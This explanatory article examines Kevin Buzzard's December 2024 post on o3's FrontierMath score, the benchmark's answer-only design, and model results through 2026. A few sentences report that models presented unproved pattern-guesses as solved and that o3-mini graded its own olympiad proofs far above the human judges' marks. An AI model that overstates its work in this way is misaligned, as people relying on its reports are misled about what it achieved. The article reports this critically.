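# Kevin Buzzard's "Can AI do maths yet?" (December 2024) and how its forecasts turned out

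## The FrontierMath benchmark and o3's score in late 2024

"Can AI do maths yet?" is a blog post that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, published on 22 December 2024. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its new model o3 could answer about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a secret collection of very hard mathematics questions on which no earlier model had scored above 2%. The score shocked Buzzard, and in the post he asked how relevant it was to the work mathematicians do. His forecasts were specific enough to compare with what happened over the next two years.

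Buzzard received his doctorate from Cambridge in 1995, took a chair at Imperial in 2004, and turned in 2017 to formalisation, the writing of mathematics in a form that a computer can check, according to the introduction to his lecture in Metacast's *Will Computers prove theorems?* He is among the best-known advocates of Lean, a programming language for formalisation, and in 2024 he began a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early that year, in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, Buzzard (2024) surveyed both language models and proof-checking software and asked whether machines that already help people compute would soon help them reason.

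### Informal and formal proof

A proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given some axioms and the theorems already derived from them. Nearly all the proofs that mathematicians write are informal. They mix prose with symbols and leave out steps that the reader is expected to supply. The sample solutions on *FrontierMath problems*, a page from Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, are informal too. One of them covers part of its argument only in the simplest case, with a note that the general case goes "similarly but with some care". An expert would probably accept that, but checking an informal proof takes an expert's time, and a fluent argument with one false step looks a lot like a correct one.

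A formal proof includes every step. In Lean, the user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the ones before it. If a step is missing, Lean rejects the proof. Users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human reviewers have approved. Writing formal proofs is laborious, because a sentence in a paper can turn into pages of code and someone has to write any definition that Mathlib lacks. Lean also cannot check whether the statement is the one its author had in mind, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof.

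### What FrontierMath asked for

FrontierMath required neither kind of proof. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024, describing hundreds of original problems from more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest of six proof problems for school students. A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one problem. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who had looked at some of the research-level problems, said they were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them.

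The problems had to be new, and Epoch AI published only a handful of samples. The software company Galois explained why in *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*. Developers train language models on almost everything on the internet, and the hard part of an advanced problem is often a trick that is easy to repeat once somebody has posted it. If a problem is public, nobody can be sure whether a model worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training data.

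Every problem also had to have an answer that a computer could check, either an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or a symbolic expression. A script compared the model's answer with the known solution and ignored the reasoning, largely because of the work that grading proofs would have required. Specialists in dozens of fields would have had to read several models' proofs on hundreds of problems, and do the same for each new model. Epoch AI later explained in *About FrontierMath*, when discussing a different set of problems, that computer verification allows testing at scale without people reading AI-written proofs each time.

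In principle, Lean could have checked the proofs instead. Lean users raised the idea within a day of the announcement, in a chat thread that Ivan Eric opened in 2024, *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...*. They also passed on what Tamay Besiroglu had said elsewhere, that Epoch AI had considered formalising the problems but Lean did not yet support the mathematics needed for some of them.

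A test that checks only final answers is of little use if people can guess them. Many IMO problems have no final answer, and Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in *FrontierMath*, pointed out that the answers to the others are typically easy to guess but hard to prove. This isn't a problem at the IMO, because human coordinators (Chen has been one) read the proofs. FrontierMath's designers assumed that a solver would have a Python console and extensive reference material, so a problem could demand specialised theory and heavy computation as well as insight. Chen wrote that, as a result, implementing an algorithm replaces writing a proof. Epoch AI wanted problems to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of a correct answer from anyone who had not done the mathematics. Reviewers checked each problem for this, and Chen found the organisers "pretty ruthless" about rejecting those that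 failed.

The format favored some subjects over others. Heather Macbeth, a mathematician in Eric's thread, noted that number theory and combinatorics made up about 34% of the benchmark's subject labels because they lend themselves to numerical answers, while parts of analysis and geometry do not. She suggested that Lean users collect problems of similar difficulty where "the proof is the point".

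Besiroglu and colleagues tried six language models on the benchmark, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models could write Python code, run it and revise their approach. None solved more than 2% of the problems, though the best models then scored above 90% on older mathematics tests. According to the announcement, the models had ample thinking time, but Auguste Poiroux, another contributor to Eric's thread, thought the set-up used little compute. Each model had a single attempt and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, whereas OpenAI advised reserving at least 25,000 for its o1 models. Claude, Grok and GPT-4o hit the limit in more than 45% of their answers. The 2% figure therefore probably understated what those models could do, though it is hard to say by how much.

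### A sample problem and its shortcut

One of the public samples asks for the number of nonzero solutions, up to scaling, of

x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

over the field with 5¹⁸ elements. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual, and there is one with 5ⁿ elements for every n. "Up to scaling" means that (x, y, z) and (cx, cy, cz) count as the same point for any nonzero c. Epoch AI put the problem in the lowest of its five difficulty bands. Even so, brute force is hopeless: the field has nearly four trillion elements, and a program that tried every pair of coordinates would face more than 10²⁵ cases.

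It can count the solutions over small fields, though. The equation has 6, 26 and 126 solutions over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements, in each case one more than the size of the field.

The rest comes from a theorem about curves over finite fields. The equation defines a smooth curve of genus 3 (the genus measures how complicated a curve is), and for such a curve there are six complex numbers α₁, …, α₆, its Frobenius eigenvalues, each of absolute value √5, such that for every n

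number of points over the field with 5ⁿ elements = 5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ).

The three small counts equal 5ⁿ + 1 exactly, so the sums of the first, second and third powers of the eigenvalues are all zero. Newton's identities, which turn power sums into the coefficients of a polynomial, then show that in the degree-six polynomial with these roots the coefficients of T⁵, T⁴ and T³ vanish. The eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs with product 5. This symmetry makes the coefficients of T² and T vanish too, and it fixes the constant term at 5³. What remains is

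T⁶ + 125 = 0.

Every eigenvalue therefore satisfies α⁶ = −125, and cubing that gives α¹⁸ = −5⁹. Six of these add up to −6·5⁹, and the number of points is

5¹⁸ + 1 + 6·5⁹ = 3,814,708,984,376.

This guards against guessing up to a point. Someone who saw 6, 26, 126 and continued the pattern would answer 5¹⁸ + 1 and be wrong, because the pattern first breaks at n = 6. But a better-informed guess would succeed. Each eigenvalue has absolute value √5, so the sum of their eighteenth powers is at most 6·5⁹ in absolute value, and no curve of genus 3 can have more than 5¹⁸ + 1 + 6·5⁹ points over this field. This maximum is the Hasse–Weil bound, a textbook result, and it is the correct answer. A solver who recognised the genus, recalled the bound and assumed that the problem-setter had picked a curve that attains it would get full marks without computing any eigenvalues, and the grading could not distinguish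 that guess from a careful solution. The same guess would fail over the field with 5¹² elements, where this curve has the fewest points the theorem allows.

A solver could also take a milder shortcut by finding six numbers that fit the three counts without checking whether any other six would fit. Epoch AI's written solution proves uniqueness, but a script that checks only the final integer gives no credit for a proof.

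The hardest sample problem has a similar gap. The task is to find, to seven decimal places, the proportion of primes p for which the order of 2 modulo p exceeds the order of 3. The order of a number modulo p is the smallest positive power to which it must be raised to leave remainder 1 on division by p. Mathematicians could justify such a proportion only by assuming an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, so the setter altered the definition of order slightly, solely to remove the error terms that depend on the hypothesis. Two of the four steps in the published solution bound what the computation leaves out. A solver could skip both, run the program until the digits stopped changing, and submit the same number.

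Five samples can't show how often models exploited such openings. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, attributed many of the models' correct answers on the harder problems to "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*). In April 2025, Buzzard (2025) passed on the mathematician Daniel Litt's explanation that guessing the right number can be much easier than proving that the guess is right.

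Two days after the benchmark appeared, Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, wrote the point-counting problem in Lean and posted the code in Eric's thread. The code is about a dozen lines long and includes a proof that 5 is prime, which Lean requires. It defines the set of points and names the number of points without computing it. A formal solution would also need a proof in Lean that this number equals 3,814,708,984,376, so guessing the answer correctly would not be enough.

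### OpenAI's announcement of 20 December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 at the end of a twelve-day series of product announcements. It was the successor to o1 and a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On the livestream, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, introduced FrontierMath as the toughest mathematical benchmark available. He said that every model on offer scored below 2% and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test time settings", according to Coconote's transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. The exact figures on OpenAI's chart were 25.2% against 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

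"Test time" refers to the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or run it many times on the same problem and combine the results, for example by taking the most common answer (a majority vote). Voting suits a benchmark like FrontierMath because wrong answers to a question with a thirteen-digit solution tend to differ from one another, so the correct answer may be the most common even if the model finds it only occasionally.

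The bar for o3 on the chart had a dark lower part and a light upper part that reached 25.2%. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The summary post *o3* put the top of the dark part at about 7% and presumed that it stood for a single attempt. A later news report, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, put the top at around 10%. The single-attempt reading matched OpenAI's charts for o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, where solid bars showed one attempt and shading showed a majority vote among 64. Outsiders could only guess whether the same convention held for o3, and with how many attempts. One guess was a vote among 128. Second Thoughts suggested 6 attempts for the dark part and about 1,000 for the light, which are close to the numbers that the ARC Prize Foundation had reported for o3 on its own test, a set of visual puzzles. The more expensive setting cost thousands of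 dollars per task on those puzzles, but OpenAI gave no such figure for FrontierMath.

The widely reported twelvefold rise, from 2% to 25.2%, reflects both a better model and much more computation, because the old score came from one attempt under a tight limit and the new one from settings that OpenAI itself called aggressive. If the dark part did mean one attempt, the like-for-like improvement was nearer to a factor of four or five, assuming similar limits on the length of the reasoning. That would still have been a big jump for six weeks.

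The 25.2% score is also slightly odd because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems. A thread that thezvi quoted in *o3 oh my* dates the benchmark version to 26 November 2024. That version had 180 problems, according to Epoch AI's later account, and 25.2% of 180 is about 45.4. Perhaps OpenAI averaged several runs or left out a few problems.

OpenAI had not released o3, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted the same day that the company had not explained how the model worked. OpenAI also did not say which problems o3 had solved. Mathematicians outside the two organisations could judge the result only from the percentage and five sample problems, without seeing any of o3's reasoning about the other problems.

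## What Buzzard argued and predicted

Buzzard was one of those outsiders, but he was already on record about FrontierMath. In the weeks before OpenAI's announcement he told the journal *Science* that AI had made only a small dent in mathematics, though people could see its potential, and that it was still a long way from answering questions like these. He also said that a system able to ace them would mean trouble for mathematicians. (The summary of his post on SegmentFault has AI in trouble instead, which must be a slip.)

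Buzzard had already compared language models with proof checkers in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, in his slides for an undergraduate lecture on whether computers would prove theorems. The first half of the December 2024 post is about the benchmark and the score, and the second half makes the same comparison as the lecture.

### The five public problems

Buzzard opened by describing FrontierMath for readers who might know language models only through ChatGPT. He noted that even the number of problems in it was a rumour.

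He then reported that he could solve two of the five samples, both in number theory, his own field. One was the point-counting problem, for which he recognised the standard method. The other involves a sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of the four terms before it. The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers.

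In the p-adic sense, two integers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. For p = 5, 25 is fairly close to 0, and 625 is closer. A continuous function sends close inputs to close outputs. The function 6ⁿ does this because 6 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. For example, 25 divides 6⁵ − 1, 125 divides 6²⁵ − 1, and so on, so 6ⁿ approaches 6⁰ = 1 as n approaches 0. The function 2ⁿ is not continuous, since 2⁵, 2²⁵ and 2¹²⁵ all leave remainder 2 on division by 5 and so never get near 1.

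The terms of the sequence are built from powers of four numbers, the roots of a polynomial of degree four, and all four roots have to behave like 6 in this example. The polynomial must therefore agree with

(T − 1)⁴ = T⁴ − 4T³ + 6T² − 4T + 1

once each coefficient is replaced by its remainder on division by p. That turns a question about continuity into a search for prime factors that four integers have in common. A computer does this instantly, and the answer is 9811. Buzzard had met the trick before. Someone who hasn't may not know where to start.

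The first two samples required advanced knowledge that Buzzard did not have to hand, and he thought the first would need at least a PhD student in analytic number theory. He expected a typical mathematics undergraduate to struggle with even one of the five. bossm0n5t3r (2024) also recorded this judgement in a Korean summary of the post in *Article Weekly, Issue 52*. Buzzard's two out of five gives some idea of why a quarter of the whole benchmark, spread over dozens of fields, looked like a lot. It is a weak human baseline, though, because he wasn't sitting a test and two of the problems happened to suit him.

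### Why 25% was a shock, and what softened it

Before the announcement, Buzzard had put AI at or slightly below undergraduate level in mathematics. He expected AI systems to pass undergraduate exams within a year, because examiners include standard questions, similar to ones students have seen, to avoid failing half the class. He thought the next step was much bigger, from recycling standard ideas to having new ones at the level of a strong final-year undergraduate or a new PhD student.

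Buzzard's evidence came from the Putnam competition, a yearly contest for undergraduates in North America, held earlier in December 2024. People had posted language models' attempts at its problems, and in April 2025 he was still calling the ones he had seen "abysmal". Because of these attempts, he had expected FrontierMath to remain difficult for language models for a while, but o3 solved a quarter of its problems six weeks after the benchmark appeared.

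The two observations can be reconciled. Putnam problems ask for proofs, and Buzzard read the answers as an examiner would. A model that often reaches the right number through an argument with many gaps would do badly on the Putnam but could do quite well on FrontierMath, which checks only the final answer.

Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI was shocked too, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. He said so the day after the announcement, and he expected o3 to "crush the IMO" because of its score. But he also gave a breakdown of the benchmark that made the score less surprising. About 25% of the problems were in the style of the IMO or undergraduate mathematics. Another 50% were at the level of graduate courses or qualifying exams, which many American PhD students must pass before starting a thesis. The last 25% were problems for early-career researchers. Scientific American later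 described the three tiers similarly, as undergraduate, graduate and research level.

Even people who had followed the benchmark closely had not known this. On 21 December, the Lean user Jason Rute pointed out in Eric's thread that the much-quoted remarks by Gowers and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, were about the hardest tier. Tao had called the problems extremely challenging, and readers had assumed he meant all of them. *o3*, which had called them "really hard math problems", soon carried a correction saying that most were easier than its author had thought.

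Buzzard found the difficulty breakdown hard to reconcile with the five sample problems, none of which he would have classed as undergraduate level. Even the point count, which Epoch AI had put in its lowest difficulty band, relies on a theorem about curves that most students meet in graduate school, if at all. Nobody outside Epoch AI could tell whether the samples were harder than the typical problem or Epoch AI was using "undergraduate" loosely, perhaps to cover problems that need little ingenuity once the solver knows the theorem. Buzzard also pointed readers to an article by Frieder and colleagues on the shortcomings of mathematical datasets.

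If Glazer's figures were right, though, o3's score was compatible with Buzzard's earlier view that AI had not got past undergraduate level. A model could score 25% by solving every problem in the bottom tier and no others. The score did not show that o3 had done this, since it could have missed some easy problems and solved some hard ones.

This is why Buzzard named 50% as the score to watch for. To reach it, even a model that solved every bottom-tier problem would have to solve a third of the harder ones. Most of those are at qualifying-exam level, and he was waiting to see a model solve problems at that level, which he said would be a big breakthrough. Best of AI's *Can AI do maths yet?* (2024), a short summary of the post, likewise describes him as less surprised after Glazer's statement and looking ahead to harder problems.

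One weakness of the threshold is that it uses a problem's tier to judge what kind of mathematics a model can do. A tier describes what a person would need to solve the problem properly. If a model can guess the answer, solving a middle-tier problem is not evidence of graduate-level ability.

### Numbers and proofs

Buzzard's larger objection, which would have applied to any score, was that research mathematicians spend most of their time trying to prove theorems or looking for ideas that will help them do so, and only occasionally need a particular number. He cited Richard Borcherds, a Fields medallist whom Epoch AI had interviewed for the benchmark, who had said that producing numerical answers was not the same as coming up with original proofs.

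The first problem of the 2024 IMO is a good illustration. It asks for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n,

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. A few minutes of experiment suggest that the answer is the even integers. That is correct, and an answer-only benchmark would give full marks for it.

A proof takes longer. If α = 2k for an integer k, the sum is k·n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n, so the even integers work. Adding an even integer to any α therefore changes the sum by a multiple of n, so it is enough to rule out every nonzero α with −1 ≤ α < 1.

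- If α is positive, take the first n for which nα is at least 1. The earlier terms are all 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1. Since n is at least 2, this is not a multiple of n.
- If α is negative, take the first n for which nα is less than −1. The earlier n − 1 terms are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n + 1), which is not a multiple of n either.

This is an easy problem by IMO standards, and the proof is still most of the work.

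Borcherds's point is about what the benchmark measures, and it doesn't settle whether a model that is good at finding numbers will also be good at proofs. Glazer evidently thought it would, since he based a forecast about a proof contest on a score for numerical answers. Buzzard was not willing to make that inference, and this was probably his biggest disagreement in the post with the people most impressed by o3.

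### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already written proofs that nobody needed to doubt. In July 2024 the company announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO, including the one above. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains that it is built on AlphaZero, the method DeepMind had used for superhuman game-playing programs. AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to be proved, a move is a line of Lean, and the player wins when the list is empty. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search tries them out, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. Lean checks the proofs, so the system can practise on a huge number of problems without anyone marking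 its work. *AlphaProof and the IMO* suggests that this might make AlphaProof easier to scale up than a language model that writes prose.

In April 2025 Buzzard similarly argued that further progress would need a trusted verifier. He contrasted the poor Putnam answers with the respectable IMO score of DeepMind's system, which used Lean.

But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. As Buzzard stressed, this was also school-level mathematics, for which Mathlib already had nearly all the definitions. Joseph Myers observed in Eric's thread that AI for olympiad problems had been developing faster than Mathlib's coverage of olympiad mathematics, because more people wanted to build the AI than to extend the library.

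### Who marks the proofs

Buzzard thought that machines might reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, and he expected an argument about marking if they did. He expected some systems to submit Lean code, which needs very little marking, and others to submit prose. He doubted that language models reason carefully, so he thought the prose would need close reading.

A small change to the olympiad proof above shows why marking proofs is hard. Suppose a model handles positive α correctly and then writes that the negative case follows by symmetry. This sounds reasonable, and the conclusion is true, but rounding down isn't symmetric. For α = −½, mirroring the argument gives n = 2 and a sum of −1. The sum is really ⌊−½⌋ + ⌊−1⌋ = −2, which is a multiple of 2, so the step fails. An experienced marker would catch this in a page of school mathematics. In a forty-page research paper, the same kind of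 slip could take a specialist days to find, and a model can write such papers far faster than specialists can read them.

One solution would be for software to translate prose proofs into Lean, which would then check them. Siddhartha Gadgil, who was working on this, listed three requirements in Eric's thread in November 2024: a program that fills in the steps a human author omits as obvious, a search tool that finds the Mathlib version of each theorem the author cites, and a way to catch mistranslations by trying to disprove them. He thought the last was the weakest. So at the time of Buzzard's post, machines could write Lean proofs only for a narrow range of mathematics, and nobody could trust the prose proofs they could write about anything.

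Buzzard wanted machine proofs to be correct and to help people understand why the theorem is true. A formal proof found by search can pass every check but teach its readers very little. Alex Meiburg, another member of Eric's thread, made a similar point the day after the post. He reckoned that a million dollars of computing would be a fair price for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, because of the mathematics people would develop by studying it. He would also be pretty satisfied if the money bought a "cool new theory" instead of a proof.

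Buzzard concluded that AI was improving quickly but still had a long way to go. Rute, another Lean user, was less cautious, and wondered on the day of OpenAI's announcement whether models might soon solve the kind of open problem that a graduate student solves for a first paper.

### The forecasts

The post contains six claims about the future that can be checked, at least roughly.

1. **AI will pass undergraduate mathematics exams within a year.** This is right if, by December 2025, a model could get a pass mark on ordinary university papers that it had not seen, with its scripts marked like a student's. Competition problems such as the Putnam's are a much harder test and don't count against it.

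2. **AI may reach gold-medal level at the IMO in 2025.** As of mid-2025 no system had done so, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*. The forecast comes true if a system's proofs of that year's problems earn enough marks for gold from competent markers. Keeping to the contestants' time limit would make it a clearer success. Buzzard put this as a possibility, so a near miss would not count for much against him.

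3. **Machine entries at the IMO will raise a marking problem.** For this to be right, some of the leading entries have to be in prose, with people needed to judge them. If every serious entry came in Lean, it would be wrong.

4. **FrontierMath will hold out for a while.** Buzzard held this view before o3 and reported it as one that the score had shaken. It can be rescued if o3's correct answers came mostly from the easiest quarter and the other three-quarters went on resisting for a year or two. Rapid progress on the graduate and research tiers would sink it.

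5. **A score of 50% will be a big breakthrough.** He set no date, so the test is what else models could do by the time they got there. If they could also write sound proofs at the level of a qualifying exam, he picked a good marker. If they could find the numbers but not the proofs, he picked a bad one.

6. **AI is still far from passing the "undergraduate barrier", and nobody knows when it will.** The second half can hardly be wrong. The first half would be, if within a year or two AI was producing original proofs that mathematicians would accept from a PhD student.

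## What the 25% meant, and FrontierMath since

When Buzzard wrote his post, he had heard only a rumour about how many problems FrontierMath contained. Epoch AI published the number the next month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a statement about OpenAI's ownership of the problems and access to them. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

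### The funding dispute

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying or who would see their work. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against emailing problems or using online editors, which gave the impression that the problems would stay with Epoch AI. Epoch AI first thanked OpenAI in a revision of its paper on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, but the revision did not mention that OpenAI had the solutions.

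Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started. In its defence, it said the contract required OpenAI's permission for any public disclosure. It had asked before announcing the benchmark in November and got permission only ahead of the o3 launch. However, Epoch AI also said that the contract left it free to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it had told only some of them. Besiroglu apologised on Epoch AI's behalf and said it should have negotiated harder.

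He also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems. The agreement was only verbal, and critics doubted that anyone could check compliance even with a written one. A company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. According to The Decoder, Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately, but he wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

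If a developer has trained on the solutions it holds, its models should do worse on the holdout set, the problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from March 2026. On Tiers 1–3, the original problems, the model solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results show no sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions. Using the score to guide research would probably raise both figures, though, so this comparison would not detect it. The results also concern a later model, so they are only indirect evidence about the o3 of December 2024.

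In a January 2025 post called "Think of a number", Buzzard tried another way around the ownership problem. He set out to collect hard problems with numerical answers himself. A collection that no AI company owned would have been easier to trust, but its answers would have been just as easy to guess.

### Testing the released o3

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own test results on 18 April. The o3 model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), while o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%.

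Part of the explanation is that the public o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed in December, as OpenAI confirmed to the ARC Prize Foundation, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons. OpenAI may have used more computing per problem, or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts). It had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

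The change in problems can explain only part of the gap. If all 180 were still in the larger set, a model that solved only the 45 or so behind OpenAI's score would get about 45/290, or 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model or the computing it used.

The dark part of OpenAI's December bar also ended at roughly 10%, which supports the guess that it represented a single ordinary attempt. Glazer noted that OpenAI had given two very different scores for each of o3 and the smaller o3-mini. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher level of performance from the models. OpenAI's 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a system that nobody outside the company could use.

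### Right answers and bad proofs

Buzzard's objection that finding a number is not proving a theorem applied to both scores. People could begin testing in early 2025, after OpenAI released o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, more than o3 had, but Epoch AI measured 11% for o3-mini.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former IMO silver medallist, describes testing o3-mini on proof problems from a Hungarian school competition. The model did about as well as the best eighth-grader in Hungary. One problem it never solved concerns a grasshopper that jumps around the positive integers and lands on each exactly once. The task is to determine whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive integer exactly once.

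They can. Suppose the grasshopper has made finitely many jumps. It jumps to a number N far beyond any it has visited, then back to m, the smallest number it has not yet visited. From m it jumps to a still larger number N′, then forward by d, the smallest length it has not yet used. If N and N′ are large enough, no landing place or length repeats. By repeating these steps forever, the grasshopper visits every number and uses every length.

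The proof needs one idea and no calculation. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader found a solution, but o3-mini kept getting even the yes-or-no answer wrong. The post's author had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers, and found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. Perhaps many FrontierMath problems also needed fewer ideas than their setters thought. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest tier, barely below its overall score, so the tiers were a poor guide to which problems would be difficult for the model. Epoch AI's own tests, however, showed a clear drop after the first tier. If OpenAI's figures are right, they count against Buzzard's plan to treat a score of 50% as a sign of graduate-level ability.

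Glazer countered that he had read o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and he found the model fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking, which isn't guessing, at least not in the crude sense. But some problems left more room for guessing than others. Daniel Litt had written that he did not fully take in the requirement that problems be guess-proof, while another contributor had treated it as critical.

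Much better evidence came from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems for school students. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could get into training data. Each model attempted every problem four times. The four judges had each been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection. They wrote a marking scheme, and two of them independently marked each solution out of 7. They did not know which model had written it, though five models added later were not fully anonymous.

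Seven of the eleven models scored below 5% of the 42 available points, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. A May 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did best with 30%, and the released o3 got 22%, mostly from the two easiest problems. By then, leading models were matching top human contestants in competitions that require only numerical answers.

Problem 5 shows how both can be true. It asks for all positive integers k such that, for every positive integer n,

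(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is an integer, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 this is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. A few more values of n suggest that every even k works, and that is the correct answer. The judges also wanted a proof that even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, worked out that the even numbers satisfy the condition and then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a single, clearly marked result.

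The models often generalised from a pattern in small cases without proof, and they almost always presented the problem as solved. They were also poor at marking. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9. This suggests Buzzard was right to worry about who would mark prose proofs.

Perhaps the most telling comparison is between o3-mini and the released o3. They scored 11% and about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's tests, but o3 earned ten times as many points on the olympiad. The settings may have differed, and this comparison covers only two models. Still, in spring 2025 a reader could infer very little from a model's FrontierMath score about how well it wrote proofs.

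### Top scores up to March 2026

Tier 4 had 50 problems, each of which took a professor or postdoc several weeks of research to create, according to Digital Applied (2026). The first top score was 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. AI World quoted the mathematician Igor Pak as saying that some problems might remain unsolved for 50 years.

Progress on Tiers 1–3 was slow at first. By October 2025 the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, barely more than OpenAI had reported for o3 ten months earlier. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted 165 problems out of 290, or 57%, that any model had ever solved. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI guessed that more runs alone would never take the existing models past 70%.

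Single runs were also noisy. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no earlier model had solved, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that mathematicians who read its solutions were mostly positive, though some complained of imprecision, so at least some of the right answers on the hardest tier now had decent reasoning behind them.

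| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | – | Crouse |
| Mid-2025 | o4-mini | – | 6% | AI World |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | Epoch AI |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch AI |

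Some of the rise in late 2025 reflects a change in the rules. In November, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because newer ones kept running out. The same change had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%.

GPT-5.4 Pro reached Buzzard's 50% mark about fifteen months after he named it. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* adjusted the results of Epoch's competition for human teams to estimate that a typical team would score around 30% on the benchmark, and that the teams combined would score 52%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The estimate is shaky, because the same adjustment would have given o4-mini 37%, about twice its actual score.

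### The June 2026 revision

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the benchmark with a second version. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI had originally estimated an error rate of 7%, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

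There had been earlier signs of errors in the public problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes taking five minutes to notice that the sample problem about the orders of 2 and 3 made no sense as printed. The problem had been public for four months, and apparently nobody had told the setter. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of another public problem, after finding that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed. Far fewer people can read the problems in a secret benchmark and catch such mistakes.

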